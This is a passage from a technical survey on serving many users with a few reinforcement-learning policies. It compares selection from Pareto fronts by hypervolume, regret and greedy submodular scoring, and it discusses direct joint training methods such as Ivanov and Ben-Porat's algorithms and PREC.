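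With finitely many states and actions, every dominated policy is dominated by some Pareto optimal policy. Selecting the k policies from a Pareto set, which Ivanov and Ben-Porat accept as technically possible, therefore loses nothing in principle if the set is complete. An approximate set may lack the policies that should be selected.

### Which policies a sweep has to find

The utilitarian objective needs only a small part of the front. Once every user has an assigned policy, as Ivanov and Ben-Porat point out, the problem splits into k separate ones. The policy that serves group G should maximise the group's summed reward:

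$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i\in G} V_i(\pi)$$

This is a weighted sum with equal weights for the members of G and zero for everyone else. Weighted sums are therefore enough for the utilitarian objective, even if policies must be deterministic and weighted sums cannot reach some parts of the front.

Nobody knows the groups in advance. There are 2ⁿ − 1 groups of n users, which is 1,023 for ten users and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. A candidate set with a best policy for every group would contain a best set of k policies for any k, but no designer could train that many policies.

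An example with four users shows what a sweep can miss. The letters in it do not refer to the car service's policies.

| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Specialist for user 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The other three users have similar specialists. A designer might reasonably train one policy with equal weights and one for each user alone. Those five runs produce A and the four specialists, but not B or C. A run that gives users 1 and 2 equal weight finds B only if their combined weight is more than 60%.

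A rough match between the weights and a group is enough, but even that is unlikely with many users. If an algorithm draws a weight vector uniformly for 100 users, the chance that the vector puts at least 90% of its weight on a given group of 50 is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

The number of possible groups is much lower when users form a smooth family. In Ivanov and Ben-Porat's speed tasks, if each policy holds one speed, every user does best with the policy whose speed is closest to their target. Each group is then a run of neighbouring targets, and 1,000 users have only 500,500 such runs. Many of these would lead to almost the same policy.

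The egalitarian objective is harder to prepare for because the designer doesn't know which weights produce the policy that maximises each group's minimum. If policies must be deterministic, such weights may not exist. For example, if the robot taxi may run only one of its plans, worth (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), it should choose (1, 1), but a weighted-sum sweep never produces that plan.

### Hypervolume, crowding and clustering

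Many selection rules use only the shape of the front. The choice of rule matters even for the car service's three policies (fast, moderate and gentle), which have values of (12, 3), (7, 7) and (2, 9).

| Pair of policies | Sum of best values | Smallest best value | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Largest regret ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and moderate | 19 | 7 | 64 | 22% |
| Fast and gentle | 21 | 9 | 48 | 9% |
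| Moderate and gentle | 16 | 7 | 53 | 42% |

Hypervolume, the volume that the selected policies dominate, is highest for the fast and moderate policies. The fast and gentle policies would leave the carsick passenger better off and the other passenger no worse off. Hypervolume multiplies a policy's values together, so it favours policies that do moderately well on everything. But selecting k policies is useful because each policy can neglect the users who have a different one.

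The effect is stronger with four users. With the reference point at zero, B and C have no hypervolume, because each is worth nothing to two users. With it at −1 on every objective, A and B together have a hypervolume of 2,473, while B and C together have only 241, even though each user can get 10 from one of those two policies.

Crowding distance, which Liu and colleagues use to decide which policies to extend, is no better suited to choosing which ones to deploy. It always keeps the best policy for each objective, so with 1,000 users, up to 1,000 policies could tie for first place, and the rule could not determine which 50 to deploy.

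Clustering groups similar policies and keeps one from each group. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) clusters policies by behaviour as well as by value. It runs each policy 50 times and finds the five states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. The distance between two policies' behaviour is the distance between their lists of states. An evolutionary algorithm searches for clusterings that are compact and well separated in both values and behaviour, and returns several that balance the two differently.

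The tests covered four tasks with three or four objectives, using 1,000 weight vectors for each. In a highway-driving task, only 12 non-dominated policies remained. Clusters based on values and clusters based on behaviour mostly agreed no better than chance. For example, three fast policies had similar returns, but two overtook freely while the third stayed far behind the car in front.

Osika and colleagues note that two water management policies can have similar expected returns but very different risks of disaster, which is a good reason to look beyond the table of values before a safety review. For people without technical training, they suggest showing one typical policy from each cluster, such as its medoid, the member closest to the others.

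However, a typical policy may not be useful. Clustering ignores how many users want each policy. Osika and colleagues also require at least two policies per cluster, so an unusual policy can't have a cluster to itself. In the four-user example, B and C are equally far from A. The standard k-medoids method, which minimises the distance from each policy to its nearest representative, therefore rates all three pairs of A, B and C equally.

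### Limiting each user's regret

A different family of rules comes from database research, where the problem is to show a customer a few cars or houses instead of thousands. Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases*, measure how much a customer loses by seeing only the selection. For a set S chosen from candidates P, the largest regret ratio is

$$\max_{w}\left(1-\frac{\max_{\pi\in S}\sum_i w_iV_i(\pi)}{\max_{\pi\in P}\sum_i w_iV_i(\pi)}\right)$$

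where w ranges over all weight vectors and values are non-negative. For the fast and gentle car policies, the worst case is a user with a weight of 3/8 on the hurried passenger. That user gets 6.375 instead of 7, a loss of 9%.

The ratio does not change if the designer rescales a reward function, and adding candidates that nobody would choose does not affect it either. Nanongkai and colleagues prove that for any number of candidates, some selection of k keeps the largest regret ratio to at most

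$$\frac{n-1}{\left\lfloor (k-n+1)^{1/(n-1)}\right\rfloor+n-1}$$

One method keeps the best candidate for each of the first n − 1 objectives. It then divides the ranges of those objectives into intervals, forming a grid, and keeps the candidate in each cell that scores highest on the last objective. Nobody loses more than 10% with two objectives and ten policies, but the bound rises to 90% with ten objectives and 20 policies. Lowering it to 10% for ten objectives takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ policies.

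*Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) reduces the number of policies needed for a regret ratio of ε with n objectives to the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{(n-1)/2}$, which is the best possible in the worst case. Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.1 that is about 32,000 policies with ten objectives and about 3 × 10⁴⁹ with 100.

The largest regret is much lower on ordinary data than in the worst case. Nanongkai and colleagues also tested a greedy method that starts with the best candidate on the first objective, then repeatedly adds the candidate whose absence causes the largest regret. On synthetic data with six objectives, 20 selections kept the largest regret ratio to 16% or less. With ten selections, it was below 1% on most of their real datasets, but almost 17% on one with nine objectives. They suggest choosing about twice as many items as there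 are objectives, which would be about 2,000 policies for 1,000 reward functions, or two per user.

The theory also assumes that k is at least n, but a cap on the number of policies makes k smaller than n. Nanongkai and colleagues say that no bound is possible in that case. For example, if each policy serves one user and is worth nothing to the rest, and there are fewer policies than users, at least one user loses 100%.

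The n in the bound is the number of features, not the number of users. If 1,000 passengers differ only in how they weigh speed against smoothness, n is two, and ten policies guarantee each passenger at least 90% of their best available value.

Worst-case regret can also give too much weight to a preference that hardly anyone has. *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* (2018) therefore minimises the average over a distribution of users. If the designer knows all n users and counts them equally, this is the same as maximising

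$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \frac{\max_{\pi\in S}V_i(\pi)}{\max_{\pi\in P}V_i(\pi)}$$

which is the utilitarian objective after dividing each user's values by the best available to them. The division prevents a user from gaining influence merely because their rewards have larger numbers.

Another criterion applies when all users share one policy but nobody has settled how much fairness matters. Kim and colleagues study small sets of policies for this case in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*. Of the car service's three policies, such a set needs only the fast and moderate ones, because the gentle policy never has the highest welfare, however much fairness matters. The gentle policy does belong to the best pair if each passenger can have their own policy.

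### Adding up each user's best value

If the designer has every user's reward function, the most direct rule is to score a set of policies by the capped objective itself. *Maximizing Submodular Set Functions* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1981) uses the same objective to choose k facilities when each client buys from the most profitable one. *Budgeted Social Choice* (Lu and Boutilier) uses it to choose k products or parks for people who will each use only their favourite.

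Lu and Boutilier warn against taking the k most popular options. Suppose 60 users want one behaviour and 40 want another, and the table contains two near copies of the majority's policy. Choosing the two policies with the highest total value selects both copies, and 40 users don't get the behaviour they want. They prove that if people award points by rank, with equal steps between ranks, the k options with the most points can achieve as little as half the best possible score. With other ways of awarding points, the top k options can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible score.

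Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 candidates from 1,000, but an integer programming solver can rule out most of them without checking each one. Lu and Boutilier's formulation uses a yes-or-no variable for each candidate, to record whether it is in the set, and one for each pair of user and candidate, to record whether that user gets that candidate. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 users, this takes about a million variables and a million constraints, and Lu and Boutilier caution that large problems may be impractical to solve this way.

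### Why greedy selection works

The usual alternative is greedy selection, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the policy that raises the score most. Let F(S) be the sum of each user's best value in S, with F = 0 for the empty set, and suppose that no value is negative. Adding policy π raises F by

$$\Delta(\pi\mid S)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\; V_i(\pi)-\max_{\pi'\in S}V_i(\pi')\right)$$

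where the inner maximum counts as zero if S is empty. If S grows, each user's current best can only rise, so every term in this sum stays the same or shrinks. A function with this property is submodular, meaning that an addition is never worth more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. F is also monotone, because no term is negative and adding a policy therefore never lowers the score.

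These two properties are enough to guarantee a good result. Let S\* be the best set of k candidates. Adding all of its members to the current greedy set would bring the score to at least F(S\*). Because F is submodular, their joint gain is at most the sum of their separate gains, so at least one of the k members must close 1/k of the remaining gap by itself. The greedy rule picks the candidate with the largest gain, so it closes at least that much. After k steps, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original gap remains:

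$$F(S_{\text{greedy}})\;\ge\;\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\right)F(S^*)\;\ge\;\left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)F(S^*)$$

The guarantee is 75% for two policies and 63.6% for 50, and it never falls below 63.2%. It doesn't depend on the number of users or candidates. According to lecture slides from Aalto University, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better constant for every k unless P = NP. This is true even in the special case where each policy either satisfies a user or doesn't.

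In the four-user example with k = 2, greedy selection takes A first, because its total of 24 beats 20 for B and C. It then adds B, which raises the first two users from 6 to 10, for a total of 32. B and C together give 40, so the greedy pair achieves 80% of the best total. If A were worth only 5 to each user, it would tie with B and C at the first step. Picking A first would then give a final total of 30, exactly the guaranteed 75%.

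A designer can detect this kind of loss without knowing the best set. By submodularity, the best total is at most the greedy total plus the k largest gains still available. If A, B and C are the only candidates and greedy selection has taken A and B for a total of 32, adding C would gain 8, so no pair can exceed 40. The designer can then try replacing each selected policy with each unselected one. Here, replacing A with C reaches the limit of 40.

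One can also run greedy selection once from each possible first candidate. Nemhauser and Wolsey show that this improves the guarantee, but for 50 policies only from 63.6% to 64.3%. With larger caps, the check on remaining gains is therefore more informative than the general guarantee. Lu and Boutilier found greedy selection very close to optimal on real data about an election and sushi preferences.

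*When Greedy Algorithms Are Good Enough* (Kun, 2014) gives a guarantee for a greedy set that is larger than the best set it is compared with. If the greedy set has l policies and the best set has k, the greedy set achieves at least a fraction $1-e^{-l/k}$ of the best set's value. For example, if a regulator raises the cap from 25 policies to 50, greedy selection will achieve at least 86% of the value of the best set of 25.

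### How much computation selection takes

Choosing 50 policies from 1,000 candidates takes 48,775 gain evaluations. With 1,000 users, that is about 49 million comparisons, which a computer can do in well under a second. Filling in the table takes longer, because the designer has to run every candidate.

Greedy selection can skip most of the evaluations because a candidate's gain never rises as the set grows. Its last computed gain is therefore an upper limit on its current one. The algorithm ranks candidates by their last computed gains and recomputes the gain of only the top candidate. If that candidate stays on top, no other can beat it. Chen, Ishibuchi and Shang (2020), in *Lazy Greedy Hypervolume Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets*, found this method hundreds of times faster than plain greedy selection on many problems.

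The shortcut has been used for hypervolume, which is also monotone and submodular. *Top-$k$ Pareto Bandits* (2026) therefore applies the same 1 − 1/e guarantee to greedy hypervolume selection. But *Fast Greedy Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets* (2021) notes that estimated hypervolume is not strictly submodular, and with hundreds of objectives only an estimate is practical. The sum of best values avoids this problem because it can be calculated exactly from the table in one pass over the users.

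*Solution Subset Selection for Final Decision Making in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2020) points out that greedy hypervolume selection can also end up far from the best subset when k is small. On a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with hypervolume measured from the origin, the best single point is the midpoint, but the best pair is the points one third and two thirds of the way along. Greedy selection misses this pair because it picks the midpoint first and keeps it, though the pair it finds here still has 94% of the best hypervolume.

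### When values are negative

Many reward functions are penalties, such as waiting times at a traffic light. The designer can add a constant to make every value non-negative, but the guarantee then applies to the shifted total. Suppose values lie between −100 and 0, and the best set gives users an average of −10. Adding 100 turns this into 90, and 63.2% of 90 is about 57, so the guaranteed average is only about −43 on the original scale.

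The constant doesn't change which set is best or the size of the gains after the first step, so it weakens the guarantee without making the selection worse.

### Why the guarantee fails for the worst-served user

The egalitarian objective scores a set of policies by finding each user's best value in the set and taking the lowest of these. Krause and Golovin point out that the minimum of two submodular functions need not be submodular, as policies B and C show. Each scores zero alone because it gives two users no value. Together they score 10, so C adds more to the score when B is already in the set than it does alone.

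Greedy selection chooses one policy at a time, so it first takes A, which scores 6. Adding either B or C then doesn't raise the minimum. If A were worth only 0.01 to each user, greedy selection would still take it first and end with a score of 0.01 instead of 10. Greedy selection therefore doesn't guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum.

*Robust Subset Selection by Greedy and Evolutionary Pareto Optimization* (2022) gives a guarantee for greedy selection when the objective is the minimum of several functions, but the guarantee depends on how closely those functions are related. The proof requires that some single addition always closes part of the gap to the optimum. This fails when B and C are the only choices, because adding either one first closes none of the gap.

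A designer can avoid this by fixing a target and looking for the fewest policies that give every user at least that much. With a target of 10, B satisfies users 1 and 2, C satisfies users 3 and 4, and A satisfies nobody. A greedy rule that repeatedly adds the policy satisfying the most new users selects B and C. The designer can repeat the search with higher or lower targets until the set is small enough.

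Agarwal and colleagues use a similar approach for regret. If r items (here, policies) are enough to achieve some regret ratio, their algorithm finds on the order of r log r items with at most twice that ratio. If k comes from a soft limit on cost, the extra policies may be acceptable. If a regulator will review only k policies, the designer has to accept a higher regret ratio.

### Separating bad choices from missing candidates

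All the guarantees so far compare a selection with the best one from the same table. Let OPT be the best total that any k policies could achieve, and OPT(P) the best total from the candidates in P. The full loss then has two parts:

$$\text{OPT}-F(S)\;=\;\underbrace{\text{OPT}-\text{OPT}(P)}_{\text{missing candidates}}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{OPT}(P)-F(S)}_{\text{selection}}$$

In the four-user example, suppose that no pair of policies can do better than B and C.

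| Candidates | Best pair in the table | Greedy total | Loss from missing candidates | Loss from greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| A and the four specialists | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

If the candidates are only A and the specialists, the best pair is A and any specialist, worth 12 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 30. Greedy selection finds this pair, and the check on remaining gains would confirm that it is good. The largest remaining gain, from adding a second specialist, is 6, and the next largest is also 6, so the check gives an upper bound of 30 + 6 + 6 = 42 for any pair of these candidates. An integer programme would prove that 30 is the best value such a pair can reach, but neither method would reveal that B and C are missing from the candidates.

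A dense enough candidate set limits the loss. Suppose that for each policy in the best set of k, the candidates include one that is worse by at most a factor of 1 + ε for every user. The best k candidates then achieve at least OPT/(1 + ε), and with ε = 0.1, greedy selection achieves at least 57% of OPT. An ε-approximate Pareto set meets this condition, but for 100 incompatible users it would need more than 10²² policies.

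Covering the whole front is more than the task requires, since only k policies end up in the final set. For the incompatible users, a table of 100 specialists contains a best set for any k, and greedy selection finds it. A designer should therefore judge a candidate set by whether it has good policies for plausible groups of users, even if it covers the front poorly. One test is to take the users of a selected policy, train a new policy on their summed reward, and see if they gain much. Repeating this step leads to training the k policies jointly, which does not require a front.

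Errors in the table cause further loss. If every estimated value is within δ of the true one, the set with the highest estimated total has an average value per user at most 2δ below that of the truly best set in the table. Greedy selection can lose more, because a tiny error can change its first choice. If A were worth 4.99 to each of the four users, greedy selection would take B and C, for a total of 40. Overestimating A's value to each user by 0.02 would make it start with A and end with a total of about 30. With thousands of candidates, some will have high estimates by luck, so the designer should evaluate the selected policies again on fresh episodes.

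### Selecting policies at Pinterest

Pinterest evaluated many policies and took a few forward. Its home feed ranks items by a weighted sum of predicted outcomes. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to choose two of those weights for each request, from 49 combinations. The two objectives are the number of items users save and the number they see in a related-item context (impressions). A parameter α sets the importance of impressions relative to saves, and changing it gives a new policy without retraining.

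Zhou and colleagues evaluated 25 values of α on a week of logged traffic and discarded the dominated ones. They picked three of the remaining values for live tests: one that favoured saves, one that favoured impressions, and one near the bend of the front. Each test ran for two weeks on 1% of the home feed's traffic. The table shows changes from Pinterest's existing policy.

| α | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Impressions, predicted | Impressions, live |
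|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

The predictions ranked the three policies correctly on both objectives, which matters most for selection. They were less reliable for judging whether a policy would beat the existing one. For α = 0.21, impressions were predicted to rise but fell very slightly. Zhou and colleagues write that they tested only policies with no predicted loss on either objective, but the first row does not fit that rule.

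In a second experiment, they divided users into three groups by recent activity and chose α separately for each group, which is closer to selecting k policies and assigning users to them. For the least active group, the changes in saves predicted from the logs were +4.87%, +3.12% and +0.70% for the three policies, and the live changes were +1.70%, −1.42% and −2.44%. The predicted order was again correct, but two of the three policies reduced saves instead of increasing them.

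For the most active users, only one value of α had no predicted loss on either objective, so all three versions of the experiment used that value for them. A minimum standard like this may leave few policies to choose from, even on a front with 25 candidates.

The case shows that selection from a front can work in a large product with two objectives and one adjustable number. Zhou and colleagues say their method does not directly address three or more objectives, for which a single parameter would be insufficient. Their objectives are company-wide measures rather than individual users' reward functions. Twenty-five settings cover one trade-off closely but would cover very few of the groups that even ten users can form.

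## How can k policies be trained directly, without first finding the front?

A designer can train k policies directly by finding the policies and dividing the users among them at the same time. Training never involves more than k policies, so the designer does not need a table of candidates. Ivanov and Ben-Porat's two algorithms do this when the designer knows every user's reward function. PREC, a newer method, first has to learn the reward functions from users' feedback.

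### The represented decision process

Ivanov and Ben-Porat's represented Markov decision process adds k representatives to a decision process with n users. The users never act. Each representative runs one policy for the users assigned to it and has no reward function of its own. The policies don't interact, because each runs in its own copy of the environment.

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that policy j serves user i. The designer looks for the policies and probabilities that maximise

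$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{ij}\, V_i(\pi_j)$$

For fixed policies, this sum is linear in each user's probabilities, so giving each user their best policy with certainty maximizes it. The formula then reduces to the utilitarian objective.

If each of n users gets exactly one of k policies, there are $k^n$ possible assignments, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹ for 100 users and five policies and about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ for 1,000 users and 50 policies. Trying them all is impossible, since each would require k training runs.

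Both algorithms split the problem into two parts that are each much easier than the whole: picking each user's best policy, and training each policy on its group's summed reward.

### Alternating between users and policies

The first algorithm alternates between the two halves. Ivanov and Ben-Porat model it on k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. They also call it EM-like, after expectation-maximisation, a related statistical method.

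Suppose six passengers want to travel at speeds of 10, 12, 14, 20, 22 and 24, and each gets a value of 10 minus the gap between the actual and desired speeds, with a minimum of zero. The service can run two policies and starts with the groups {10, 12, 20} and {14, 22, 24}, for which the best speeds are 12 and 22. The total value is 40. The passenger who wants 20 would be better off with the second policy, and the one who wants 14 would be better off with the first. After they switch, the total is 52. Retraining the policies changes nothing, so the process stops.

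With neural networks, the designer has to estimate the values. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each policy. When policy j finishes an episode, the algorithm computes the return $R_i$ for every user i and updates the whole column:

$$Q_{ij} \leftarrow 0.95\, Q_{ij} + 0.05\, R_i$$

Each user then moves to the policy with the highest entry in their row. The averaging smooths out lucky and unlucky episodes but makes the table slow to reflect changes in the policies. An old estimate still makes up almost half of an entry after 14 updates.

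Between reassignments, each policy gets a single update with PPO, which limits how far one update can move a policy. Ivanov and Ben-Porat found that reassigning users as often as possible worked best. An update uses 2,048 transitions, so a policy trained on 2 million transitions gets almost 1,000 updates, and users have about as many chances to switch policies.

### Keeping one value estimate per user

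PPO also needs a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state. The advantage of an action is how much its outcome exceeds that estimate. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

Each policy's critic has a separate output for every user, and the algorithm combines the users' advantages only when it updates the policy:

$$\hat A_j(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}\, \hat A_{ij}(s,a)$$

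The critic also learns values for users the policy does not currently serve. If a user moves from policy 2 to policy 5, the critic for policy 5 already has an estimate for that user, so the algorithm only has to add it to the sum.

The critics share their hidden layer, as do the networks that choose the actions, so the policies do not have to learn everything separately.

### What the convergence proof assumes

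Ivanov and Ben-Porat prove that the alternating algorithm converges to a local maximum of total value. Neither step can lower the total, because each user moves only to a policy that is at least as good for them, and retraining leaves each policy at least as good for its group as before. There are finitely many assignments, so the process must eventually stop improving.

The proof assumes that each round of training finds the best possible policy for each group and that reassignment uses exact values. The tested version meets neither assumption, because it makes one PPO update per round, PPO with neural networks isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, and the table contains lagging estimates. The theorem therefore explains why the method is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that a real training run will improve at every step. It also doesn't cover the second algorithm.

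Even the idealised version can stop at a poor solution. Take Ge and colleagues' five target speeds (10, 12, 20, 22 and 100), with a tolerance of 1. Suppose the first policy starts with the four slower tasks and the second with the fastest. The first policy settles at a speed of 11 and the second at 100, so three tasks succeed. Tasks 20 and 22 fail under both policies, so switching helps neither. If tied tasks stay with their current policy, the process stops there, even though the best pair of policies would succeed on four tasks.

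This can also happen in Ivanov and Ben-Porat's speed tasks, where most users get nothing from a policy whose speed is far from their target. One remedy is to restart training from several random assignments and keep the best result, as people often do with k-means, but each restart requires another k training runs. A policy can also lose all its users. Ivanov and Ben-Porat suggest giving it a random user, so that it specializes for that user and can then attract others.

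The same alternation could work for the egalitarian objective if each policy maximised the value for the worst-served user in its group. Neither step could then lower the overall minimum. But each training round would be harder, because a minimum is not a fixed weighted sum of the rewards.

### Assigning users by gradient descent

The second algorithm learns the probabilities $p_{ij}$ along with the policies. It stores a number for each pair of user and policy, and a softmax turns each user's k numbers into probabilities that sum to one. At first a user can belong partly to several policies. The policies and the probabilities are trained to lower the same loss:

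$$L = -\sum_{j,t} c_{j,t}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}\,\hat A_{ij}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $c_{j,t}$ is the ratio of the chosen action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. PPO keeps this ratio close to 1. A single backward pass through the networks gives the gradients for both.

Ivanov and Ben-Porat explain that a user's probability of assignment rises for the policy with the highest average advantage for that user. They describe this as a relaxed form of greedy reassignment, but the two can favour different policies, because an advantage compares a policy's actions with that same policy's estimated value and so measures improvement more than quality. Suppose policy 1 reliably gives a user a return of 80, while policy 2 has just improved from 20 to 25 and its critic's estimate is still below 25. Greedy reassignment chooses policy 1, but the gradient moves the user towards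 policy 2, because the average advantage is near zero for policy 1 and positive for policy 2.

This may do little harm early in training, when the policy that improves fastest for a user is often the one that ends up serving them best. The two algorithms performed similarly in the grid experiments.

### Twenty-five users on a grid

In the five-by-five grid test, the character collects resources and returns to its starting tile. A trip of T steps earns a reward of 100 − T for every user whose resource it collected. Ivanov and Ben-Porat tried between one and 25 policies, with 1 million transitions per policy, and ran each experiment ten times.

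With 25 policies, the best possible average score is 93.6, which corresponds to an average trip of 6.4 steps. Their algorithms exceeded 90 with ten policies and 85 with three. A single policy that serves everyone has to visit all 25 tiles and return. This takes at least 26 steps, because a closed route on a grid always has an even number of steps, so the score is at most 74. Three policies therefore close more than half the gap between one policy and 25, and ten close more than four-fifths.

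The learned policies divide the map into areas, and each makes a round trip through its own. Training a specialist for each user would not produce such routes. The optimum of 93.6 is consistent with a start in the middle of one edge, from which the farthest tile is six steps away. A specialist that goes straight to its tile and returns the same way would then visit at most seven tiles, including the start. Three such specialists would cover at most 19 tiles, so at least six users would get nothing.

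The main baseline comes from research on personalised healthcare. It trains one policy for everybody, groups users by applying k-means to the resulting trajectories, and then trains a policy for each group. On the grid, the shared policy visits every tile and gives all users the same reward, so the trajectories contain no information about which users to group together. The baseline's score hardly changed as the number of policies grew.

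This test is small, but its 25 reward functions are unrelated to one another, since each concerns a different tile. The front-approximating methods compared earlier were tested on at most 16, in Park and Sung's traffic task.

### A thousand users and four robots

The larger tests used four robots simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. The users' target speeds were between 0 and 4 for HalfCheetah, 0 and 3 for Ant, and 0 and 2.5 for the other two. The tests with one, two, five and ten policies had 100 users, and the test with 50 policies had 1,000.

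Both new algorithms beat random assignment in every test with more than one policy. The clustering baseline also beat it, but generally did worse than the new algorithms, except on Ant, where it was competitive.

The assignments of users to policies help explain the difference. With five policies on HalfCheetah, both new algorithms mostly divided the users into similar-sized groups with neighbouring target speeds. The clustering baseline separated the users with low target speeds and put most of the others in one group.

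### How high the speed scores can go

The published reward formula makes it possible to calculate what a perfect method would score. If the robot moves at speed v, user i gets

$$r_i = 1 - \min\left(1,\; \frac{20\,|v_i - v|}{b}\right)$$

at each step, scaled so that a robot that holds the target speed for a whole episode scores 100.

Suppose the users' targets are evenly spread and each policy can hold its speed perfectly from the start. A policy away from the ends of the range serves the users whose targets are within b/20 of its speed, who are a tenth of the total. Their scores fall linearly from 100 at the policy's speed to 0 at a distance of b/20, so they average 50, and the policy adds 5 to the average across all users. Up to ten policies can serve separate parts of the range, so the best average score is 5k for k up to 10.

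With more than ten policies, the areas they serve overlap. If the speeds are evenly spaced, each policy serves the users within b/(2k) of its speed, and their average distance from it is b/(4k). The average score is then

$$100\left(1 - \frac{20}{4k}\right) = 100\left(1 - \frac{5}{k}\right)$$

| Policies k | Best average score | Users who score above zero | Score of the worst-served user |
|---|---|---|---|
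| 1 | 5 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | practically all | 0 |
| 50 | 90 | all | 80 |

The group's total is an average over the speeds the robot uses, so holding the best speed throughout an episode maximises it. In the real tests, the targets were random, so a policy could score slightly more than the table allows by aiming where several happened to fall close together. But a robot also has to accelerate from rest, and its speed varies with each stride, both of which lower its score.

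Three policies are enough for good service on the grid, but in the speed tasks five policies leave half the users with nothing, and every policy up to the tenth adds the same amount. How much a small cap on the number of policies hurts users depends on how many of them one policy can satisfy.

Random assignment is also a weak baseline. A policy randomly assigned a large group of users satisfies only about a tenth of them, because their targets are spread over the whole range. The average therefore stays near 5, even with several policies.

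### What a thousand reward functions add

Neither formula for the best score includes the number of users, because the users differ only in target speed. Adding users fills in the range of speeds more densely but adds no new kinds of behaviour for the policies to learn.

Ivanov and Ben-Porat note that when preferences have one dimension, an existing algorithm solves a similar problem, designing a few investment funds for many investors. They propose their model for the harder case of several dimensions, but their largest tests use one-dimensional preferences.

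Their comparison left out selection from a Pareto set and a simpler baseline, which trains one policy for each of 50 evenly spaced speeds. This baseline would use the same 100 million transitions as their largest test and could reach the best average score of 90 without learning any assignment.

That baseline requires knowing in advance that users care about speed, whereas the new algorithms discover the groups from the users' rewards alone. This is an advantage when nobody knows what distinguishes the users. The experiments therefore show that direct training can handle 1,000 reward functions with a simple hidden structure, but not that it can handle 1,000 unrelated ones or that it beats selection from a front. Ge and colleagues, whose method later beat the alternating algorithm on speed and direction tasks, add that such algorithms need many training tasks to work well.

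### When the reward functions must be learned

So far, we have assumed that the designer knows every user's reward function. In practice, people find it easier to say whether they liked what a robot did than to write a reward function. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces PREC, which trains a few policies from such feedback. One of its examples is the powered exoskeleton. The FDA requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for medical exoskeletons, and these would be hard to repeat for every user's policy.

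Each user labels a few short recordings of the robot as good or bad. PREC then works in three stages.

In the first stage, PREC pools the recordings from all users, ignores the labels, and trains a network called the shared encoder. The encoder turns each state and action into 128 numbers, from which a second network predicts the next change in the state. This teaches the encoder how the robot moves without exposing it to mistakes in the labels. PREC then freezes the encoder.

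In the second stage, PREC learns one reward model for each group of users while it works out who belongs to which group. A reward model takes the encoder's output and gives each step a score. A logistic function turns the average score of a recording into the probability that a member of the group would call it good. Let $L_{ij}$ be the probability that reward model j gives to all of user i's labels together, and $\rho_j$ the share of users expected in group j. The probability that user i belongs to group j is

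$$q_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j L_{ij}}{\sum_{l}\rho_l L_{il}}$$

Suppose two groups have equal expected size, and a user has given three labels. The first group's model gave those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.504. The second group's model gave them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.12. There is an 81% probability that the user belongs to the first group, so PREC assigns the user there. More labels soon make the assignment clear. If one model gives each of 50 labels a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.6, the odds are about 2,200 to 1 in favor of the first.

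PREC then retrains each reward model on its group's labels and repeats the assignment, eight times in all. In the third stage, it scores the stored recordings with each finished reward model and uses the scored recordings to train one policy per group, without further trials on the robot.

### Why the assignments leak

A group can shrink to one or two users during this process. A reward model trained on so few labels may fit the errors in them, which makes the next assignment worse. PREC therefore trains each group's reward model on all users' labels, with full weight for users in the group and a weight of 0.05 for everyone else.

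The leak has the most effect on small groups, which have the fewest labels. In a population of 30, the 28 users outside a group of two add labels worth 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 users, which is 41% of the total weight. For a group of ten, outsiders supply only 9%.

The same setting would not suit many groups. If 1,000 users formed 50 equal groups, each group would have 20 members and 980 outsiders, and the outsiders would supply 71% of the weight. The reward models would be too similar, so the leak has to shrink as the number of groups grows.

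Kim and colleagues prove that, with the expected group sizes held fixed, each round either raises a lower bound on how well the reward models fit the labels or leaves it unchanged. Unlike Ivanov and Ben-Porat's theorem, this result doesn't cover the value that users get from the policies. PREC groups users before it trains any policy, so two users may be put in different groups even if one policy could satisfy both, but it only has to train each policy once.

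### How well PREC served its users

The experiments used the same four robots and 30 simulated users. Each user scored a recording by a weighted average of three features, such as stability, steady direction and closeness to a target speed, and labeled it good if the score was above 0.5. PREC received the recordings and labels, but not the features or weights.

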